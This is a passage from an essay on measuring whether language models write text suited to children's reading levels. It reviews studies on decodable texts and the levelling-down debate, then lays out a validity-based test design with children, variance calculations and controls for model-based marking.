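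The best model's written answers averaged 6.2 out of 10 for grades 1–2 and 8.4 for grades 9–12. Naeem and colleagues interpret this gap as difficulty in adapting to young children, but their multiple-choice results suggest that poor questions may explain part of it. One small model answered 73 percent of the high school questions correctly but only 37 percent of those for first and second graders, even though questions for younger children should be easier and choosing an option doesn't require child-friendly writing.

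Models can also sound as if they are talking to a child without explaining anything better, as may have happened with ChatGPT's answers for "kids" in 2023. When Naeem and colleagues asked what kind of water a dispenser gives, LLaMA 3's answer began "Yay! Let me tell you a secret!" but did not mention that the dispenser also gives hot water.

### Studies with children

Researchers often ask adults to judge text written for children. In *Generating Reading Assessment Passages Using a Large Language Model*, GPT models wrote passages for an international reading test for fourth graders. The researchers selected passages with Lexile scores close to those of the originals, then asked human judges whether they suited fourth graders. This is a reasonable way to screen passages before a trial, but it can't replace giving them to fourth graders.

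In *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025), children, parents and education experts tried a story-reading tool called StoryMate. The study reports what they thought of the tool and what they wanted from it. Their opinions can help a designer make children want to read, but they don't show how much the children understood.

GPT-4 reworded the word problems in a mathematics program that pupils use in class, and the new versions had better readability scores. Pupils were somewhat more likely to master the material overall, but they made more errors on the reworded problems in some topics and fewer in others, so a better readability score did not reliably make a problem easier to solve.

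### Decodable text

Children who are just learning to read may need decodable text, which consists mainly of words they can sound out using the letter-sound patterns they have already learned. Whether a word is decodable depends on the lessons a class has had, so no general readability formula can measure it.

*Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) includes a model-written story that resembles a decodable text. In one sentence, "Pam and Pat put on their pants and grab a banana." Suppose a class has learned the short vowels and the usual sounds of single consonants. The children can sound out seven of the eleven words: "Pam", "and", "Pat", "on", "pants", "and" and "grab". They have to know the other four already or get help. (The researchers present this as a good story, although Pam and Pat go on to hand the banana to a monkey at the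 zoo.)

General chatbots have had trouble with this task. Julie Highsmith, a first-grade teacher in Florida, told Schwartz that the chatbots she used often included words with patterns her pupils had not yet mastered. Developers of specialised tools told Schwartz that they match their texts to the order in which each reading course teaches the patterns.

In an April 2026 conference paper, *AI-Generated Decodable Texts*, researchers scored texts from three such tools, Ello, LitLab and Project Read, on 24 criteria. The texts did better on letter-sound patterns than on meaning. They often contained words with several syllables or several meanings and gave children no help with them. Most of the tools had only a few texts for each pattern, so children couldn't practise it much. The pattern categories were very broad, such as "long vowels", which can be spelled in many ways. The paper reports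 no results from children.

A program could catch many of the spelling errors by checking every word against the patterns a class has learned. This would be more valid than checking FK grade, because decodability is a property of the words themselves. But it wouldn't show that practising with these texts helps children learn to read.

In *Towards Better Decodables and Better Use of Decodables*, the literacy specialist Shanahan (2026) finds the evidence for that surprisingly thin. He still favours practice with newly taught patterns, but warns that decodable texts may give children the wrong idea of how English spelling works. A child who meets only words like "map" and "grab" might expect every "a" to sound the same.

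One of the few controlled trials, *Effects of Reading Decodable Texts in Supplemental First-Grade Tutoring* (Jenkins, Peyton and colleagues, 2004), tested storybooks written by people. It randomly assigned first graders at risk of reading problems to one of two kinds of book. Both groups had the same phonics lessons, with tutoring four days a week for 25 weeks. In the first 30 lessons, one group's books were 85 percent decodable and the other's 11 percent. Both groups finished ahead of children who had no tutoring and did not differ from each other on any of the final tests.

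Each group had only about 40 children, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. But the books differed greatly, so it is hard to believe that a model's story would become useless if 75 percent of its words were decodable instead of 85 percent. The phonics lessons may matter more than the exact percentage.

### The dispute over levelling down

Teachers can now rewrite a seventh-grade text for an older pupil who reads at a third-grade level, but they disagree about whether they should.

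The argument in favour is that easier versions of class texts give struggling readers a chance to take part. A twelve-year-old who can't read the class text on Vikings will learn little from it and have nothing to say in the discussion. Teachers have long prepared easier versions by hand, but few have time to do it for every pupil and every lesson. Jean Gunderson, who helps struggling readers in South Dakota, told Schwartz that AI writes stories and questions in minutes that used to take her hours, although she still has to prompt it precisely and sort through the results.

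This argument only works if the pupil understands the easier version better, and Shanahan, in *AI and Reading Comprehension*, is not convinced that she will. He accepts that a model can turn a 1000L text into a 500L one, but says the few studies on comprehension have mixed results and inadequate analysis. The Google trial found a small gain, but its readers were adults.

The argument against levelling is mainly about its effects over months and years. Pupils learn many words by reading, and a rewritten text contains fewer new ones. A pupil who always reads about "bright objects", as in one of Day and colleagues' rewritten passages, will not learn the word "quasar". She also gets less practice with long sentences and unfamiliar phrasing, which she will eventually have to read without help.

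Rewriting a text for another reading level can also weaken its style. The linguist Thomas Juzek told Schwartz that the rewrite may change the tone or meaning without the teacher noticing. In *We Must Stop Using AI to ‘Level-Down’ Our Students* (July 2026), the teacher Shuller imagines the line "Stay gold, Ponyboy" from S.E. Hinton's *The Outsiders* rewritten as "Keep being good and special, Ponyboy."

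Shuller was a literacy coach in New Jersey when eighth-grade classes there began reading *All Quiet on the Western Front*. On a colleague's advice, Shuller recommended that teachers use the AI tool Diffit to produce third-grade summaries of the chapters for pupils in special education. Shuller also used the tool with a pupil who had dyslexia and ADHD. The pupil showed no interest, waited for Shuller to give her the answers, and forgot the content between sessions. Her special education teacher saw no improvement either. Shuller went back to reading and rereading the original with pupils, discussing it, and teaching the vocabulary and background.

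This is one teacher's account of one pupil, who might have struggled just as much with the novel. It is also about summaries, which remove far more than difficult words, so a chapter rewritten at full length might have held her interest better. But the account does describe a risk that a readability score can't detect: a pupil may be able to read every sentence and find nothing in the text worth remembering.

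Research partly supports the critics. Education Week's *How Should Teachers Select Books for Young Readers?* (2026) reports that in some studies, keeping struggling readers on easy books held back their progress, and that the levels publishers assign to books don't reliably predict which ones a pupil will find difficult. One reason may be that texts at the same level can differ substantially in the words a reader must know, as Bruner et al. point out in *The Role of Text Vocabulary*, a study of first graders. A teacher who moves a child down a level may therefore be choosing a book with harder words.

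However, the research against keeping pupils on easy books doesn't show that teachers should never use them. Shuller recommends hard texts with a lot of help, which a pupil reading *All Quiet on the Western Front* alone doesn't get. The 2025 meta-analysis on expertise found that beginners learn more with more support, but that support can come from a teacher as well as from a simpler text. The most useful experiment would compare hard texts taught with a teacher's help to simpler texts over several months, and nobody seems to have done this yet with texts levelled by a model.

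Until someone does, the choice should depend on what the lesson is for. If pupils are learning how volcanoes work, an easier passage that keeps and explains words like "magma" seems a sensible way to include a weak reader. If they are studying a novel, the author's language is part of the lesson. A pupil could read an easier version first to get the story, then work through a page of the original with her teacher.

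## How to design a valid test of writing for an audience

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose a measure that was easy to apply and then worked out what its results could show. A test can also start from the claim it has to support. Suppose a company wants to claim that, when asked to write for reader R, its model produces text that suits R, repeatedly and across topics. Each part of that claim could be false while the rest is true, so each part needs its own evidence.

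### From the claim to the evidence

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argues that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. On this view, the Flesch-Kincaid formula is neither valid nor invalid. Its score is good evidence that a passage has short words and sentences, but poor evidence that the passage suits a nine-year-old.

Messick describes two main ways a test score can be misleading. The test may miss part of what it is supposed to measure, as a readability formula does when it ignores the ideas in a text, or the score may be affected by something irrelevant. For example, a child who reads a passage about the Moon may answer questions correctly because she has a book about it at home, or incorrectly because the questions are harder to read than the passage.

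Messick wants six kinds of evidence, from the content of the test to the social consequences of using it, which is more than most research groups could afford. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, offers a more practical method. The researcher writes out every step of reasoning from the score to the conclusion, then collects evidence for the most doubtful steps. Without such a plan, Kane warns, people tend to collect whatever evidence is convenient. For the company's claim, the steps might look like this:

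| Part of the claim | How it could be false | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "asks its model to write for reader R" | The model responds to only one wording of the request | Requests worded as different teachers would word them |
| "text that suits" | The text looks easy, but readers don't understand it or it omits something they need | Comprehension questions, measures of effort and a check of the facts |
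| "R" | The text is easy for everyone and not fitted to R | Readers at several levels, with versions for several levels |
| "repeatedly" | The next answer to the same request is much worse | Several passages for each request |
| "across topics" | The model writes well about animals and badly about electricity | Topics drawn at random from a list |

A claim about a tutor would need another row for level drift.

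Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, one of the systems in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) simplifies answers about diabetes. It met its Flesch-Kincaid target for all 20 test questions, two of them after a retry, and people rated its answers 4.76 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding. These results support claims that the system reaches its target score and that people find its answers easy to understand. A claim that patients understand more about diabetes would need evidence of what they had understood.

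The word "suits" also needs a definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend starting with everything people might mean by a concept, then narrowing that to an explicit definition before choosing how to measure it. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), people who judged explanations mentioned the wording, the sentences, the examples, the amount of detail and whether the content belonged to a particular stage of education. No single test covers all of these. In the design below, a passage suits a reader if she understands the points her teachers think she needs, doesn't struggle, and isn't told anything false. Teachers can dispute this definition without knowing how language models work, which is one reason Wallach and colleagues want to settle definitions first.

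*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 percent of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but only 53 percent gave evidence that it did so.

### A test with 720 children

Suppose a research group wants to test the claim for science passages at grades 3, 5 and 8. It draws 24 topics at random from the school science standards. For each topic, it prepares a one-page source, and teachers mark the facts that a reader at each level needs. The model then writes two passages per topic and level, each in a separate chat, for 144 in all. The group picks the wording of each request at random from a list supplied by teachers, so differences between the two passages include the effect of wording.

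The readers are 720 children, 240 at each of the three reading levels. Each child's level is set beforehand by a standard reading test, since school grade is a poor guide to it. Each child reads six passages, two written for each level, and ten children from each group read each passage, for a total of 4,320 readings. No child reads about the same topic twice, because the first version would help with the second. *Predicting Text Readability from Scrolling Interactions* (2021) followed the same rule and asked the same questions about an article whichever version people had read.

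The researchers collect four kinds of data:

- For prior knowledge, the children take a short test on the topics a week earlier, with different questions.
- For comprehension, they answer eight questions per passage. The group writes these from the source before the model has written anything, and someone reads them aloud so that a weak reader doesn't fail because of the question. One question asks for a written explanation, which raters mark without knowing which version the child read.
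- For effort, they rate each passage, and a smaller group also does a secondary task like the one with tones described earlier.
- For meaning preservation, two raters compare each passage with the marked facts and note anything missing, changed or added.

Grouping children by reading level alone doesn't separate the effects of reading skill and age. If half of the grade 3 group were eight or nine and the other half were twelve, the researchers could check whether the same passages suited both. A twelve-year-old who reads at a third-grade level may need easy words but still follow harder ideas. If the two halves did best with different versions, reading level alone would not adequately describe reader R.

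### Does each group do best with its own version?

A cheaper study that gave each group only the passages written for it could not distinguish between the three systems below. The scores are invented. Each cell shows the percentage of questions a group answered correctly with the versions for grades 3, 5 and 8, in that order, with the group's own version in bold.

| Readers' level | System A | System B | System C |
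|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | **60**, 50, 35 | **60**, 55, 50 | **60**, 50, 40 |
| Grade 5 | 65, **70**, 60 | 75, **70**, 65 | 74, **70**, 66 |
| Grade 8 | 68, 76, **80** | 90, 85, **80** | 80, 80, **80** |

All three systems have the same bold numbers, but only System A writes for its readers. With System B, every group does best with the easiest version, so a teacher could give that version to the whole school.

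A simple measure of calibration is the average score with the version written for a reader's group minus the average with the other versions. For System A it is 70 − 59, or 11 points, and for System B it is 70 − 70, or zero. The measure is always zero if easier text helps every group by the same amount, because each group and each version counts equally in both averages. Statisticians call a difference like System A's an interaction, since the effect of the text depends on the reader.

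Researchers also need to check which version each group did best with, because one number isn't enough. System C's difference is 5 points, although no group does better with a harder version. The strongest readers score 80 with every version, perhaps because the questions were too easy to reveal a difference. Checking each group's best version also shows the direction of any error. If fifth-grade readers do best with the version for grade 3, the model's text for grade 5 is probably too hard.

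The result also depends on what the questions cover. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) wrote three questions for each paragraph of the *Guardian* articles later used in the eye-tracking study. Readers can answer all of them from any of the three versions, so the questions test wording fairly, but they don't cover the extra explanation that is often the main advantage of a harder version. If a test used only such questions, strong readers would have little to gain from the version written for their level, and a well-calibrated model might look like System B or C.

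In this design, four of the eight questions are about facts that every version should contain, and four are about causes that the grade 3 version may leave out. The questions about causes favour fuller explanations, but only for readers who can follow them. The researchers should report the two sets separately, so that the grade 3 version doesn't appear to fail because it omits causes its readers didn't need.

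The group publishes its rule for success before the model writes a word. It might require that:

- each group averages at least 55 percent with its own version;
- no other version beats that by more than 2 points;
- the calibration difference is at least 5 points;
- effort ratings are no worse than for passages by experienced teachers;
- 95 percent of passages contain every marked fact and no false one.

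System A would pass the first three conditions, while Systems B and C would fail the second. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, and instructions for taking medicine would need much stricter ones. Setting the thresholds before the test stops researchers from choosing the range that makes the model look best. The choice of range can change the result completely, as the sixty school passages showed.

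### More topics or more repeats?

The averages above will vary by chance, so the researchers need to estimate their precision. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972, to divide the variation in scores among its sources and predict how much a different design would reduce it.

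Here is an invented breakdown for fifth-grade readers given their own version. The standard deviations are in percentage points, and each variance is the square of its standard deviation.

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 8 | 64 |
| Repeats of a request | 4 | 16 |
| Readers | 15 | 225 |
| Raters | 2 | 4 |
| Everything else | 20 | 400 |

"Everything else" includes a child's interest in a particular topic, lucky guesses and a bad morning. Each source matters less when the average covers more examples of it:

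error variance = 64 ÷ topics + 16 ÷ passages + 225 ÷ readers + 4 ÷ raters + 400 ÷ readings

The design has 24 topics, 48 passages at this level, 240 readers, four raters and 480 readings. In that order, they add 2.67, 0.33, 0.94, 1.00 and 0.83 to the error variance, for a total of 5.77. The standard error is the square root of this total, or 2.4 points, so the 95 percent margin is ±4.7 points. In the next table, only the numbers of topics and repeats change.

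| Topics | Repeats per topic | Passages | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 24 | ±5.8 points |
| 12 | 4 | 48 | ±5.7 points |
| 24 | 2 | 48 | ±4.7 points |
| 48 | 1 | 48 | ±4.1 points |

Doubling the topics narrows the margin of error by more than a point, while doubling the repeats barely changes it. For a fixed number of passages, adding topics always improves precision at least as much as adding repeats, because a passage on a new topic is also a new attempt by the model. But repeats take less work, since every topic needs its own source and questions. And with only one passage per topic, testers couldn't tell whether a failure came from an unreliable model or a hard topic. Two repeats per topic seem a reasonable compromise, since the claim includes the word "repeatedly".

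A model can be unreliable even if its average is measured precisely. By these figures, single passages would vary around the average with a standard deviation of √(64 + 16), or about 9 points. If the average were 70, readers would score below 55 on roughly one passage in twenty. Asking the model for another passage on the same topic would help little, because most of the variation comes from the topic.

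However, the researchers can't find the bad passages from raw averages. With ten readers per passage, a passage with a true average of 60 would average below 55 about a quarter of the time by chance. They have to estimate the share of bad passages from the variances or recruit more readers for each passage.

The breakdown in a real evaluation can differ greatly from the invented table above. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which three models judged 141 answers. The choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the result, and prompt wording for less than half a percent. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. Adding two more prompts and eight repeats of everything cut it by only another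 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. In a multiple-choice knowledge test, which needed no judge, the questions were the largest source of variance, and asking each one three times wasted most of the budget. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find out which source dominates.

### If models do the marking

Raters are expensive, so researchers will be tempted to have a model mark the children's explanations. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how this can look more reliable than it is. The example uses simulated scores for 120 short requests by learners of English, marked by three models with four wordings of the instructions. When the same model marked the same text again with the same wording, agreement was about 0.93 out of 1. But a researcher who wants a result that would hold for other models and wordings has to count their disagreements as error:

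reliability = variance between texts ÷ (variance between texts + error variance)

With one model, one wording and one run, the ratio is 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, while four calls split across two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88. These figures come from the variances Kishore put into the simulation, so they illustrate the method and don't describe any actual model.

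Kishore also built a length bias into the simulated models, which gave longer texts higher marks than people did, by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale for a typical difference in length. The combined score still correlated at 0.88 with human marks and passed the usual tests of agreement. Only a direct check against length revealed the bias. In a reading test, this bias would reward older children for writing more, and could make the grade 8 version seem better suited to them. People should mark a sample of the explanations, and the researchers should check whether the gap between human and model marks grows with length.

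### Control texts and questions

Passages written by experienced teachers give a baseline for judging the model's scores. If fifth-grade readers average 70 with the model's passages and 71 with the teachers', the model is doing well, even if 70 sounds low. The comparison also helps distinguish hard topics from bad writing. If children do poorly on electricity with both sets of passages, the cause is probably the topic or the questions.

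Human-written levels are not a perfect standard. Vajjala and Lučić (2019), in *On Understanding the Relation between Expert Annotations of Text Readability*, point out that there is little experimental research on how experts' labels relate to readers' comprehension. So the same children should read the teachers' passages too. Nor do these levels match grade levels neatly. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) calculated FK grades for 64 articles rewritten for adult learners of English at three levels:

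| Version | Mean FK grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 8.40 | 1.70 |
| Intermediate | 10.10 | 1.69 |
| Advanced | 11.19 | 1.87 |

The levels' average Flesch-Kincaid grades are in the right order, but neighbouring levels overlap so much that a single article's grade is weak evidence of its level.

A second control uses pairs of passages with the same FK grade that differ in something the formula doesn't count. Changing "The air cools at night, so drops form on the grass" to "The air cools at night, and drops form on the grass" keeps the same number of words and syllables, but the reader has to infer that the cooling causes the drops. A whole passage edited like this would test cohesion. To test idea density, one passage could introduce three ideas with an example of each, and the other nine ideas in sentences of the same length. If readers do equally well with both passages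 in a pair, either the difference doesn't matter to them or the questions are too crude to detect it.

The effect may vary with the reader, so every group should read these pairs. In an eye-tracking experiment by Biler (2021), second-language readers looked at a target word for longer when the passage lacked cohesion. Beginners and advanced learners both did this, whether the vocabulary was easy or difficult. Native speakers showed no such effect.

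The third control is the original passage with its sentences in random order, which leaves the FK grade unchanged. Children should understand this version less well. If they don't, the questions probably cover only isolated facts.

Finally, some children should answer the questions without reading the passage. Berzak and colleagues trained a language model to answer four-option questions the same way. It got 47.1 percent right on RACE, a widely used reading test for computers, and 37.2 percent on their own questions, while random guessing would get 25 percent. If children who haven't read a passage get 45 percent right and those who have get 70 percent, reading it added only 25 points. Test designers can replace questions that most children answer correctly without the passage.

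Berzak and colleagues also design each wrong answer to represent a different kind of error. One misinterprets the relevant part of the passage, one uses information from elsewhere in it, and one has no basis in the passage. A child who chooses the first kind has found the relevant part but misunderstood it. A version that produces many such answers probably needs a better explanation. If children often choose answers with no basis in the passage, they may not have understood it at all.

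### Cost, children and new models

The obvious objection is cost. The main test needs 720 children, and one teacher-written passage for each topic and level would add 72 passages and 360 more children at the same rate. That is about 45 classes of 24, before counting the smaller controls. A trial of this size is feasible, since Google's had more than 4,500 adult participants, but no company will repeat it for every new model. A staged design would save the children for questions that only they can answer:

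1. For every new model, programs check thousands of passages for FK grade, surprisal and missing facts, and several model judges rate them. These checks can reject a model but can't show that its passages suit anyone.
2. About 60 children and a few teachers try out the questions on a small set of passages. The researchers remove bad questions and estimate the variances.
3. The full crossed test takes place once, with the controls.
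4. After that, 180 children check a smaller sample whenever a new model is very different, the automatic scores change sharply, or a year has passed.

The check in step 4 could use 12 topics with one passage per level, read by ten children from each group. With the invented variances, the margin for one group's average would be about ±7.5 points, so the check could detect a serious failure but not a slight decline. Reusing topics for which the group already has teacher-written passages would make the check more sensitive, because some of each topic's difficulty would cancel out.

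The full test also lets researchers find out which automatic measures are worth using. They can run the same kind of paired test as Gruteke Klein and colleagues, with children's comprehension in place of eye movements. A measure that passes could replace readers between checks. It would need a new check once developers began to train models or edit text to score well on it, because the evaluation would then be circular.

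Testing children is better than not testing them, because teachers already give pupils text written by models, and without a test nobody records whether the pupils understand it. Some people will still object, particularly since the crossed design deliberately gives weak readers passages that are too hard. The risk from reading a difficult page about evaporation is small, but a child who struggles with reading may take it as another failure. Adults should screen every passage first, parents should give consent, and researchers should tell the children that the study is testing the passages and that they can stop at any time.

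The hardest objection to answer is that the company may replace its model before the last child has finished reading. Kishore advises researchers to record the exact version and date and to archive the output. The group can generate all 144 passages in a day, so it at least knows which version it tested. A result for a retired model doesn't apply to its successor, but the questions, the teacher-written passages and the children's scores on those passages remain useful for years. The questions should stay private, or later models may learn to write passages that suit them.

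A company that can't pay for readers can still make a narrower claim, such as that 90 percent of its passages fall within Achieve the Core's Flesch-Kincaid range for grades 4–5. Salaudeen and colleagues defend using imperfect measurements this way. The claim is inexpensive to check, and a teacher can see that it doesn't cover what her pupils will understand.
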